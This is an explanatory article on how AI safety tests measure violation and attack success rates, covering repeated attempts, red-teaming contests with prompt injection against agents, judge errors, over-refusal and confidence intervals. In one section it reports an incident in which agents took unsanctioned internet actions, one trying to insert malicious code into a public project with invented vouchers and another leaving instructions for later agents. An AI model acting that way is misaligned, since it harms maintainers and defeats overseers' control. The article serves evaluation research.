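Their main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Huang's team tested a new attack method against an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old. For the new method, they collected 392 outputs per prompt, used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if the judge agreed. For the old method, they judged a single output per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of a violation per output has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 outputs,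 so the different ways of counting successes could explain much of the gap.

The published numbers don't show whether the old method is as good as the new one. The old method generates 500 variants of each prompt as it runs, and Huang's team scored only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would score 392 of those variants and count the best.

They then ran an experiment of their own to find out where the high rates came from. They took 49 outputs per prompt at each of many model settings, including a range of temperatures. For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. Higher temperatures had made many prompts less likely to succeed on any given attempt, but had lifted others from practically no chance to a small one. In the terms of the invented example, the model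 had become less patchy and more even, with almost the same average. (A smaller version of Llama 2 behaved less neatly, and its one-shot rate also rose with temperature.)

If repetition alone can succeed this often, elaborate attacks should beat it before anyone calls them effective. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, each allowed about 50 attempts per prompt, with a baseline that allowed one attempt with the unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat with the same 160 prompts, but allowed 50 attempts. Its success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others below 0.6.

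The rerun used a different judge, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The 160 prompts also include some fairly innocent questions, which makes a high rate easier to reach. The main point still holds, because a method allowed fifty attempts can't be fairly tested against a baseline allowed only one.

Feng and colleagues argue that best-of-k rates at large k are the more faithful measure of risk, because real attackers can automate thousands of attempts. An attacker might not be able to pick out the harmful reply from hundreds of others, however. When Chouldechova and colleagues let a separate scoring model choose the reply, the success rate was only modestly lower than when the judge itself chose. But the two models had been through similar training, and an attacker might not have such a good substitute. The appropriate k depends on whom the tester is worried about. One attempt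 is about right for a customer who asks the bank's assistant a question and accepts the answer, but far too few for a fraudster who can automate attempts.

Rates with the same name can differ in more than the number of attempts. Suppose an attack has two variants, each of which works on a different half of the prompts. The success rate is 50% for the best single variant, but 100% if the attacker can choose a variant for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both rates. Researchers may also tune an attack on the same prompts they later score it on, which inflates its success rate. Many papers describe the calculation vaguely, and their code often omits it, so even a careful reader can't always tell what a rate measures.

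### Two public competitions

The same data can show near-total failure or fairly good resistance, depending on what counts as a trial. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public contest sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people tried to make agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 succeeded.

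That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the participants broke all 22 models, each on every behaviour they targeted. The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that Gray Swan ran on 13 models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, contributed to the analysis. The 464 participants had to plant instructions in material that an agent would read while working, such as an email or a web page. They could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them, and succeeded with 8,648.

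| Trial | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| One user session | 12.7% | – |
| One submission for judging | – | 12.8% |
| One model | 100% (22 of 22) | 100% (13 of 13) |

Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, so an attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failed attempt. This is reasonable, since participants had usually seen that it hadn't worked. Dividing by submissions would have quadrupled the rate and mostly measured how well participants recognised their own successes.

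CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack on every model, so the models do not differ if each model counts as a single trial. Per attempt, the success rates differed sharply, from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of 17. Counted by behaviour, participants broke Claude on 13 of 37 and Gemini on all 37, a factor of less than three.

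The per-attempt figures differ from one-shot rates, which average over a fixed set of prompts, because these participants chose their own attacks and targets. In 2025 the organisers awarded prizes partly for the total number of successes, so anyone who found a working attack had a reason to reuse it wherever it might work. Beginners, meanwhile, added failures, so a more skilled crowd attacking the same models would have produced a higher percentage.

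Comparisons between models within one contest are more reliable. In the later contest, Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's success rate and the number of people who had attacked it. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so the ranking didn't depend much on when the contest ended. The researchers still warn that effort was uneven and that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

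A success in the contest shows only that an attack worked once. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks against the same models those attacks had broken, many failed. Replays worked comparatively well against the Claude and GPT models, but even there the success rate was only somewhere above half. One would expect this if many attacks had a moderate chance of working and were recorded after a lucky attempt.

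They also replayed all 2,679 selected attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates were far above those in the contest because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. Gemini had been the weakest model in the contest, but Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, did worse in the replay, at 53%. The organisers of the 2025 contest ran a similar test with 4,700 selected attacks and 19 models. With one query per behaviour, attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

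The two contests have almost the same success rate per attempt (3.4% and 3.2%), but this is a coincidence. It doesn't show that agents had become no safer in between, because every part of the threat model had changed. The later contest had a stricter criterion for success, since an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as cause the harmful action. The tasks were also different. Participants in 2025 could talk to the agent directly over several turns, while those in the later contest had a single opportunity to plant their text.

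### Counting an agent's actions or its runs

An agent can break a rule without an attacker's involvement, and it has many opportunities to do so in a single run. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems. Staff had been running agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

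If a trial is one run, the violation rate is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.156 actions per run. Written as 15.6%, this average could be mistaken for a percentage of runs, but it would exceed 100% if agents misbehaved often enough. A rate per action would need the total number of actions as its denominator. If each run had contained 500 actions, which is a guess for illustration, the 19 would be about 0.03% of the total. The count of 19 also depends on how the reviewers separated one action from the next, because most of the 19 belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent.

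A rate per run is effectively a best-of-k rate, where k is the number of actions in the run. If the invented bank let its assistant move money, and each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, a task of 10 actions would go wrong 1% of the time and a task of 100 actions almost 10% of the time. Comparing per-run rates between an agent with short runs and one with long runs therefore repeats the mistake of comparing one output with 392.

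The 8.2% also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the ten affected runs were Mythos 5's. That is 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the five other models.

These rates apply to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

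The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If AISI had isolated the runs from each other, fewer might have gone wrong, even with the same models.

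## Who decides that an output breaks the policy

AISI's reviewers had to decide which actions were unsanctioned before they could count 19 of them. Every violation rate depends on a decision like this, and two testers may disagree on what counts as a violation even if they agree on what counts as a trial.

### From a rule to a criterion

The invented bank prohibits investment advice that it has no licence to give, but a judge can't apply that rule as it stands. Suppose a customer says she is 30 and asks what to do with her savings, and the assistant replies that people her age usually do well to hold shares. One compliance officer might call this general information and another advice. To settle such cases in advance, the bank could write a criterion that a reply breaks the rule if it recommends a product, or a type of product, based on what the customer has said about herself. The reply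 about shares would then be a violation. If the bank deleted "or a type of product", the same reply would be acceptable and the violation rate would fall, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

Even careful criteria leave some replies hard to classify. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open models in ten languages, which AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union ran together. The test had an acceptance criterion for each of five kinds of harm, but human annotators still found replies that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable", so the organisers added a third label, "N.A.". Some annotators changed their own verdicts when they saw a prompt again. In at least five of the languages, models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave partial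 instructions for the harmful act, so people writing criteria have to state whether a warning changes the verdict.

### Prompts that break no rule when answered

Some test prompts can't reveal a violation because even a full answer would be within the policy. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 uses that AI companies prohibit, and Chouldechova's team reused them in its experiment on repeated attempts. Several of them have this problem, such as one on adult content that asks for tips on using dating apps.

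Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They concluded that answering one prompt would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were not violations. Many of the prompts are only questions about whether the model can do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, and answering yes is not itself lobbying. But the policy also prohibited "facilitating" these activities, so general advice on how to lobby might also be a violation, which is one reason so many prompts were borderline.

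Chu's team reported a success rate of over 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models and took this as evidence that attacks worked despite OpenAI's prohibition. But only one of the ten prompts in this test was a clear violation, so a model that refused it and answered the other nine could have a 90% attack success rate without clearly breaking the policy. Llama 3 did refuse that prompt.

The invented bank can avoid this by asking its compliance officers, before the test, whether a full answer to each prompt would break a rule. It should report borderline prompts separately.

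### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

With sound prompts and a clear criterion, the judge will still miss some violations and flag some acceptable outputs. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags wrongly. If these rates are the same for all outputs:

- Expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

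Suppose a system has a true violation rate of 1%, and a seemingly accurate judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are violations, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 acceptable outputs. The tester reports 288 violations, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged items as systems get safer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, an FPR of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms. At a true rate of 80%, the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02 would report only about 72%, because it would miss far more violations than it wrongly flagged. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 17%. The judge overestimates rates below that point and underestimates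 rates above it, so it understates the difference between safe and unsafe systems.

A judge can also create a gap between two systems that have the same true violation rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but it flags the second system's outputs more often. For the first system, it flags 76% of the violations and 16% of the acceptable outputs, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. Readers told only that the judge is "80% accurate on both" would not know that its errors had produced the gap.

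Something similar has happened with real models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual safe responses for harmful ones. In another comparison, a rule-based judge gave their attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

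False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts at a prompt will produce at least one false alarm 39% of the time. A system that never broke the policy could then have a best-of-50 rate of 39%. In practice, the figure would be lower because replies to the same prompt resemble one another, and so do the judge's mistakes about them.

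### Checking model judges against people

To measure a judge's error rates, researchers ask people to label some of the outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests, used 500 outputs. The annotators didn't know which model had produced an output or what the judge had decided. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 outputs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which studies agents that keep a memory of earlier work, used 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with the memory and one without.

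| Study | Outputs with human labels | Violations the judge flagged (TPR) | Acceptable outputs the judge flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 98% | 14% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 87% | about 13% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 855 | 95% | 4.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 855 | 99% | 16.5% |

The rates for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* differ from the "false positive rate" of 3.7% and "false negative rate" of 9.6% that it reports, because those are shares of all 270 outputs. The formula uses wrongly flagged outputs as a share of acceptable outputs, and missed violations as a share of all violations. Both of these rates are about 13%.

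The two rows on memory show how much a judge's uneven mistakes can inflate an effect. Memory raised the share of unsafe replies from 13% to 34% by the judge's count, but from 10% to 21% by the human count. Memory did make the agents less safe, but the judge's count almost doubled the size of the effect.

The judges in all four of these rows catch most violations, but other judges miss many. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 outputs on which people had already voted. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the violations, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general language models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Judges also do badly on agent runs, which are long. The UK AI Security Institute reports that two model judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of agent runs and, in most languages, were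 more lenient than the annotators. Better instructions may not help. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, giving the judges worked examples changed how readily they flagged an output but did not consistently bring them closer to the human labels.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models, ran an automatic judge over the outputs, and had people label 6,642 that the judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 22% of cases. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would give 50%, four other judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time. They would have scored better over a complete run, because the subset left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the flagged outputs are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. For one of the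 models, the attack that tried the most variants had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms.

Using several judges is not a reliable fix either. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request.

Testers often summarize a judge's performance with one figure, its rate of agreement with people. For example, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that its judge, which checked for hate speech, matched human labels on 87.6% of 900 new outputs. This figure is useful for comparing judges on the same outputs, but it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A useless judge can also score well. If about 2% of the invented bank's outputs are violations, a judge that never flagged anything would be about 98% accurate.

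### Correcting the measured rate

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

- Estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the invented bank's compliance officers label a sample of outputs and find that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. The measured 3.0% becomes (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 2.2%, which is about 45 violations in the 2,000 outputs. The judge probably caught 40 of them, missed 5, and added 20 false alarms.

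The estimate depends heavily on the FPR. If the FPR were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the estimate would halve to 1.1%. If the TPR were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimate would rise only to 2.5%. The officers would have to label many hundreds of acceptable outputs to tell an FPR of 0.01 from one of 0.02, because even 500 would produce, on average, only 5 false alarms in one case and 10 in the other.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin of error for the corrected rate that includes uncertainty in both error rates. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide might do for a system that fails a third of the time, but it's much too wide for the bank. A random sample of 200 of the bank's outputs would also contain only four or five violations, too few to estimate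 a TPR.

The officers could add violations from earlier tests to the sample. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the sample has a different mix of violations and acceptable outputs from the run, provided the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether an output is a violation. That is a strong assumption, because the old violations people remember may be more blatant than new ones and therefore easier for the judge to catch. Labelling a random sample from the run itself avoids the assumption but takes more work.

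Error rates can also differ between rules. The bank's judge flagged only 2 of the 500 outputs on customer data, or 0.4%. With the overall FPR of 0.01, the corrected rate for that rule would be about −0.7%, which is impossible. The judge probably makes fewer false alarms on this rule than on investment advice because account data are easy to recognise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimation method that lets error rates vary between groups of outputs, but every group then needs enough labels of its own.

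The correction fails when the judge can hardly tell violations from acceptable outputs. TPR − FPR is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimated error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers also reuse one labelled sample to correct the results of two systems. In an experiment where the judge marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong, TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Reusing the labels could make the better model appear worse with high confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. Testers comparing systems should therefore have experts label a sample of outputs from each.

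No formula can correct for violations that a judge cannot detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the patterns of failure that people had identified. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing. That 0% puts no upper limit on the true violation rate, because a judge that cannot detect whole patterns of failure will miss them however many conversations it checks. A long run without flags would have been mildly reassuring if the judge had missed individual violations at random.

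### When experts disagree

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that the experts either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* did not always agree. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.69:

- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

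Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters in safety tests because violations are rare. If two compliance officers each flagged 3% of the bank's outputs at random, they would agree on 94% of them.

Some disagreements are mistakes that a second look would correct. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, 18 annotators labelled 3,000 outputs and a senior reviewer settled the differences. This works less well when people dispute the policy itself. If licensed advisers can't agree on whether the reply about shares is advice, a reviewer's ruling produces a definite count but hides that the rule doesn't determine the answer.

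The bank could report a range instead. Suppose its advisers reread the 30 outputs that the judge flagged as unlicensed advice. They agree that 14 are violations and 6 are not, but disagree about the other 10. Without adjusting for violations the judge missed, the rate for this rule is 2.8% if the disputed outputs are acceptable and 4.8% if they aren't. The bank could then narrow the range by rewriting the criterion, much as the DEF CON organisers amended OLMo's model card.

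Model judges disagree over the same kind of rule. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges rated a language model's replies to questions that called for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges were far more permissive. The judges agreed more on violence. The researchers measured consistency and had no human labels, so they can't determine which judge was right, and there may be no right answer without a criterion on regulated advice.

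### Grading severity

Some testers ask labellers for a grade because a yes or no doesn't record severity. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from an explicit refusal (1) through partial compliance with caveats (3) to full compliance (5), and the researchers counted level 3 and above as harmful. A threshold of 4 would have lowered every success rate or left it unchanged. The scale measures how far the model went along with a request, not how much damage the reply could do, so instructions that would never work could still score 5.

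Grades are harder to agree on than a yes or no. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and human annotators on safe versus unsafe replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and lower agreement on graded scores. One remedy, partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised the kappa between judge and annotators from 0.64 to 0.67 in *IndicSafe*. *IndicSafe* concludes that many of the differences come from borderline cases, but the small rise leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

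If the invented bank graded its 60 flagged outputs by likely damage, it might find 40 minor, 18 serious and 2 critical. It could then report that 3.0% of outputs were at least minor violations, 1.0% at least serious, and 0.1% critical. An average grade would be less useful, because it could improve when minor violations fell even if the assistant leaked more account balances.

### Refusing what the policy allows

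Over-refusal is the opposite error to a violation, and testers need a separate set of prompts to measure it, all of which the policy allows the assistant to answer. The harmless prompts that compliance officers remove from a violation test are a good start. Suppose the invented bank collects 200 such questions, about how index funds work or how to recognise a scam, and the assistant declines 30 of them, or 15%. The bank's engineers then tighten the instructions, which cuts the violation rate from 3.0% to 1.0% but raises over-refusal to 40%. A manager who saw only the violation rate would approve the change. Combining the two rates into one score wouldn't help her much, since someone would first have to decide how many customers the bank may turn away to prevent one violation.

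Vij and colleagues reported the numbers of acceptable replies and refusals, and found that most refusals gave reasons or suggested a lawful alternative. Recognising a refusal also takes judgement. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid an outright "no", which would be impolite, so a judge that looked for one would have undercounted refusals.

The criterion for a violation also determines which refusals are excessive. For example, an assistant might decline to discuss a customer's savings. That refusal is correct if the bank adopts Claude Haiku's standard that a language model shouldn't give financial advice, but it counts as an over-refusal under the more permissive standard.

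## How certain a rate is, and what zero violations prove

Even if compliance officers checked every verdict by hand, the invented bank's 3.0% would still depend partly on chance. The bank could have written 400 other prompts, and the assistant might answer the original prompts differently tomorrow. A second run could easily give 2.4% or 3.6%, so a manager who reads "3.0%" needs to know how far the true rate might be from it.

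### The margin around a rate

Testers usually answer with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test. For a rate measured on n independent trials, the simplest version is:

- Standard error = √[rate × (1 − rate) / n]
- 95% interval = rate ± 1.96 × standard error

If the bank's 2,000 outputs were independent, the standard error would be 0.38 percentage points and the interval would run from about 2.3% to 3.7%.

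Intervals like this were rare in language model testing until recently. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who worked at Anthropic, complained that developers treated the highest number as the best and seldom checked whether a difference could be noise. The paper collects standard formulas for calculating the uncertainty in a single rate, comparing models and deciding how many questions a test needs. Most later statistical work on these tests has built on the paper or disputed it.

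The simple formula assumes that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals captured the true value 92.5% of the time. Those simulations spread the true values evenly between 0 and 1, but violation rates are usually close to zero, where the formula does much worse. With a true rate of 1% and 100 independent trials, there is a 37% chance of seeing no violations, in which case the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. Overall, its intervals capture the true rate only about 63% of the time.

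The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids this. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which the observed count or a lower one would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would occur 2.5% of the time. For 60 violations in 2,000 independent outputs, the interval runs from 2.3% to 3.8%.

Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. The choice hardly matters for the bank's 60 violations, since the exact and Wilson intervals have the same limits to one decimal place. When a launch depends on the upper limit and the counts are small, an interval that is slightly too wide seems safer than one that is too narrow.

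### Failures that come in clusters

All these intervals assume independent outputs, but the bank's 60 violations came from only 24 prompts. If one output to a prompt breaks the policy, another output to the same prompt does so about half the time, compared with 3% for an output picked at random. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, from 0 if outputs to the same prompt are no more alike than any others to 1 if they always agree. For the bank, ρ is (0.5 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), or about 0.5.

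With m outputs per prompt, the loss of information is:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
- Effective sample size = n / design effect

The bank's design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so its 2,000 outputs carry about as much information as 667 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √3, to about 1.7–4.3%.

Sending each prompt more often would barely narrow the interval. Collecting fifty outputs per prompt instead of five would cost ten times as much and only narrow it to about 1.8% to 4.2%. For the cost of the original run, the bank could send 2,000 different prompts once each and get an interval of 2.3% to 3.7%, but it would not learn which prompts fail repeatedly.

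The right interval also depends on what the bank wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the bank only cares about its 400 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the interval shrinks to about 2.5% to 3.5%. Treating all outputs as independent therefore gives an interval that is too wide for the 400 prompts and too narrow for the questions customers might ask. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly on a fixed set of science questions but not on the wider population of such questions.

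*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives another example that left this choice unclear, the document Anthropic published with Claude 2 in July 2023. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which a reply was more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, that is 1.2%, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual replies, and Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 replies were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Anthropic did mention that one of the prompts drew harmful replies about half the time, much like the bank's 24.

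Different prompts can also fail together. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Similarly, safety prompts often share a template because a tester writes one scenario and then varies the wording.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using fewer templates by repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, so they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with ten.

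The correlation within templates was 0.74. If the invented bank had written its 100 fraud prompts as ten variants of each of ten scenarios, and the variants were as correlated as Qiu's, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. The 100 prompts would give about as much information as 13 independent ones. But ρ can be much smaller. On programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of 0.034 between tasks from the same project.

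Testers can't always estimate ρ from their own results, because a test with very few sources contains almost no information about how sources differ. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier data instead and widened the intervals to match. The widened intervals for concentrated sets captured the true score 93% to 98% of the time. When Qiu scored each problem by the best of 16 attempts, however, they captured it only 76% of the time with ten templates. Intervals around best-of-k violation rates may also be unreliable, although Qiu tested mathematics and programming ability, and violations may cluster differently.

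### The rule of three

Suppose the invented bank's engineers repair the assistant, and the testers send it 100 new, independent prompts on fraud and find no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. The exact upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 2.95%. For any number of independent trials n without a violation:

- 95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

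This approximation is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. It is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is on the upper limit. A two-sided interval would reach 3.6%. Finding no violations in 100 prompts is thus compatible with an assistant that helps with fraud on about one prompt in 34, which was the old assistant's average violation rate.

The denominator needs the same care as for an ordinary rate. If the bank sent each of the 100 prompts five times and saw no violations in 500 outputs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% if all the outputs were independent, but 3% if the five outputs to a prompt always agreed. With a correlation of 0.5 between outputs to the same prompt, dividing by the design effect of 3 gives 167 effective trials and a bound of about 1.8%. Kaur advises against this shortcut, because the exact formula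 is meant for a whole number of real trials, and recommends modeling the clustering directly. The beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own chance of failing, gives a bound of about 1.3%.

The bound rises much further when prompts share scenarios. If the 100 prompts were ten variants of each of ten scenarios, and the variants of a scenario always gave the same result, the bank would have only ten independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

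The bound also applies only to what the judge flags, so if the judge catches 90% of violations, an upper bound of 3% becomes about 3.3% for all violations.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows how high the violation rate could still be after a test finds no violations. An auditor who already has an opinion about the system may also want to know how far the result should change it, and Kaur's paper addresses this question. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and much of it decades old. Its main contribution is to work out, before anyone runs a safety test, what conclusions a test of that size can support.

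Kaur begins with two rival hypotheses about the system. In the main example, it breaks the policy on either 0.1% of prompts or half as many, 0.05%. The test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. A system with the higher rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

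- Likelihood ratio of a clean result = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n

The likelihood ratio here is 0.77, so an auditor multiplies the odds that the system has the higher rate by 0.77. Starting from even odds, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 44%. The 520 prompts without a violation are therefore only weak evidence against the higher rate.

One violation in the 520 prompts would give a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favour of the higher rate. A violation is twice as probable per prompt under that rate, but the 519 acceptable results slightly favour the lower one. An auditor who started at 50% would then put the probability of the higher rate at 61%. The table uses Kaur's figures to show the same auditor's updated probabilities for several pairs of rates.

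| Rates under comparison | Violations expected in 520 prompts | Probability of the higher rate after no violations | Probability of the higher rate after one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 5.2 or 2.6 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 2.6 or 1.3 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.52 or 0.26 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.05 or 0.03 | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, a clean result is strong evidence because the worse system would be expected to produce about five violations. In the bottom row, neither system would be likely to produce any, so the clean result says almost nothing about which one the auditor has. A single violation is then the more informative result. The two are equally informative at a crossing rate:

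- Crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)], where r is the lower rate divided by the higher

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the crossing rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than one violation, and the reverse is true below it. Above about 0.27%, twice the crossing rate, even one violation supports the safer hypothesis, because the worse system should have produced more.

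Kaur uses this result to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the argument is convincing for common failures. However, the 0.13% depends on which two hypotheses the auditor chooses, so it is easy to read too much into it. If the alternative were a rate ten times lower instead of two times lower, the crossing rate for 520 prompts would be about 0.25%. The 0.13% also doesn't apply to a claim that the system never fails, because one confirmed failure refutes that claim whatever the failure rate is.

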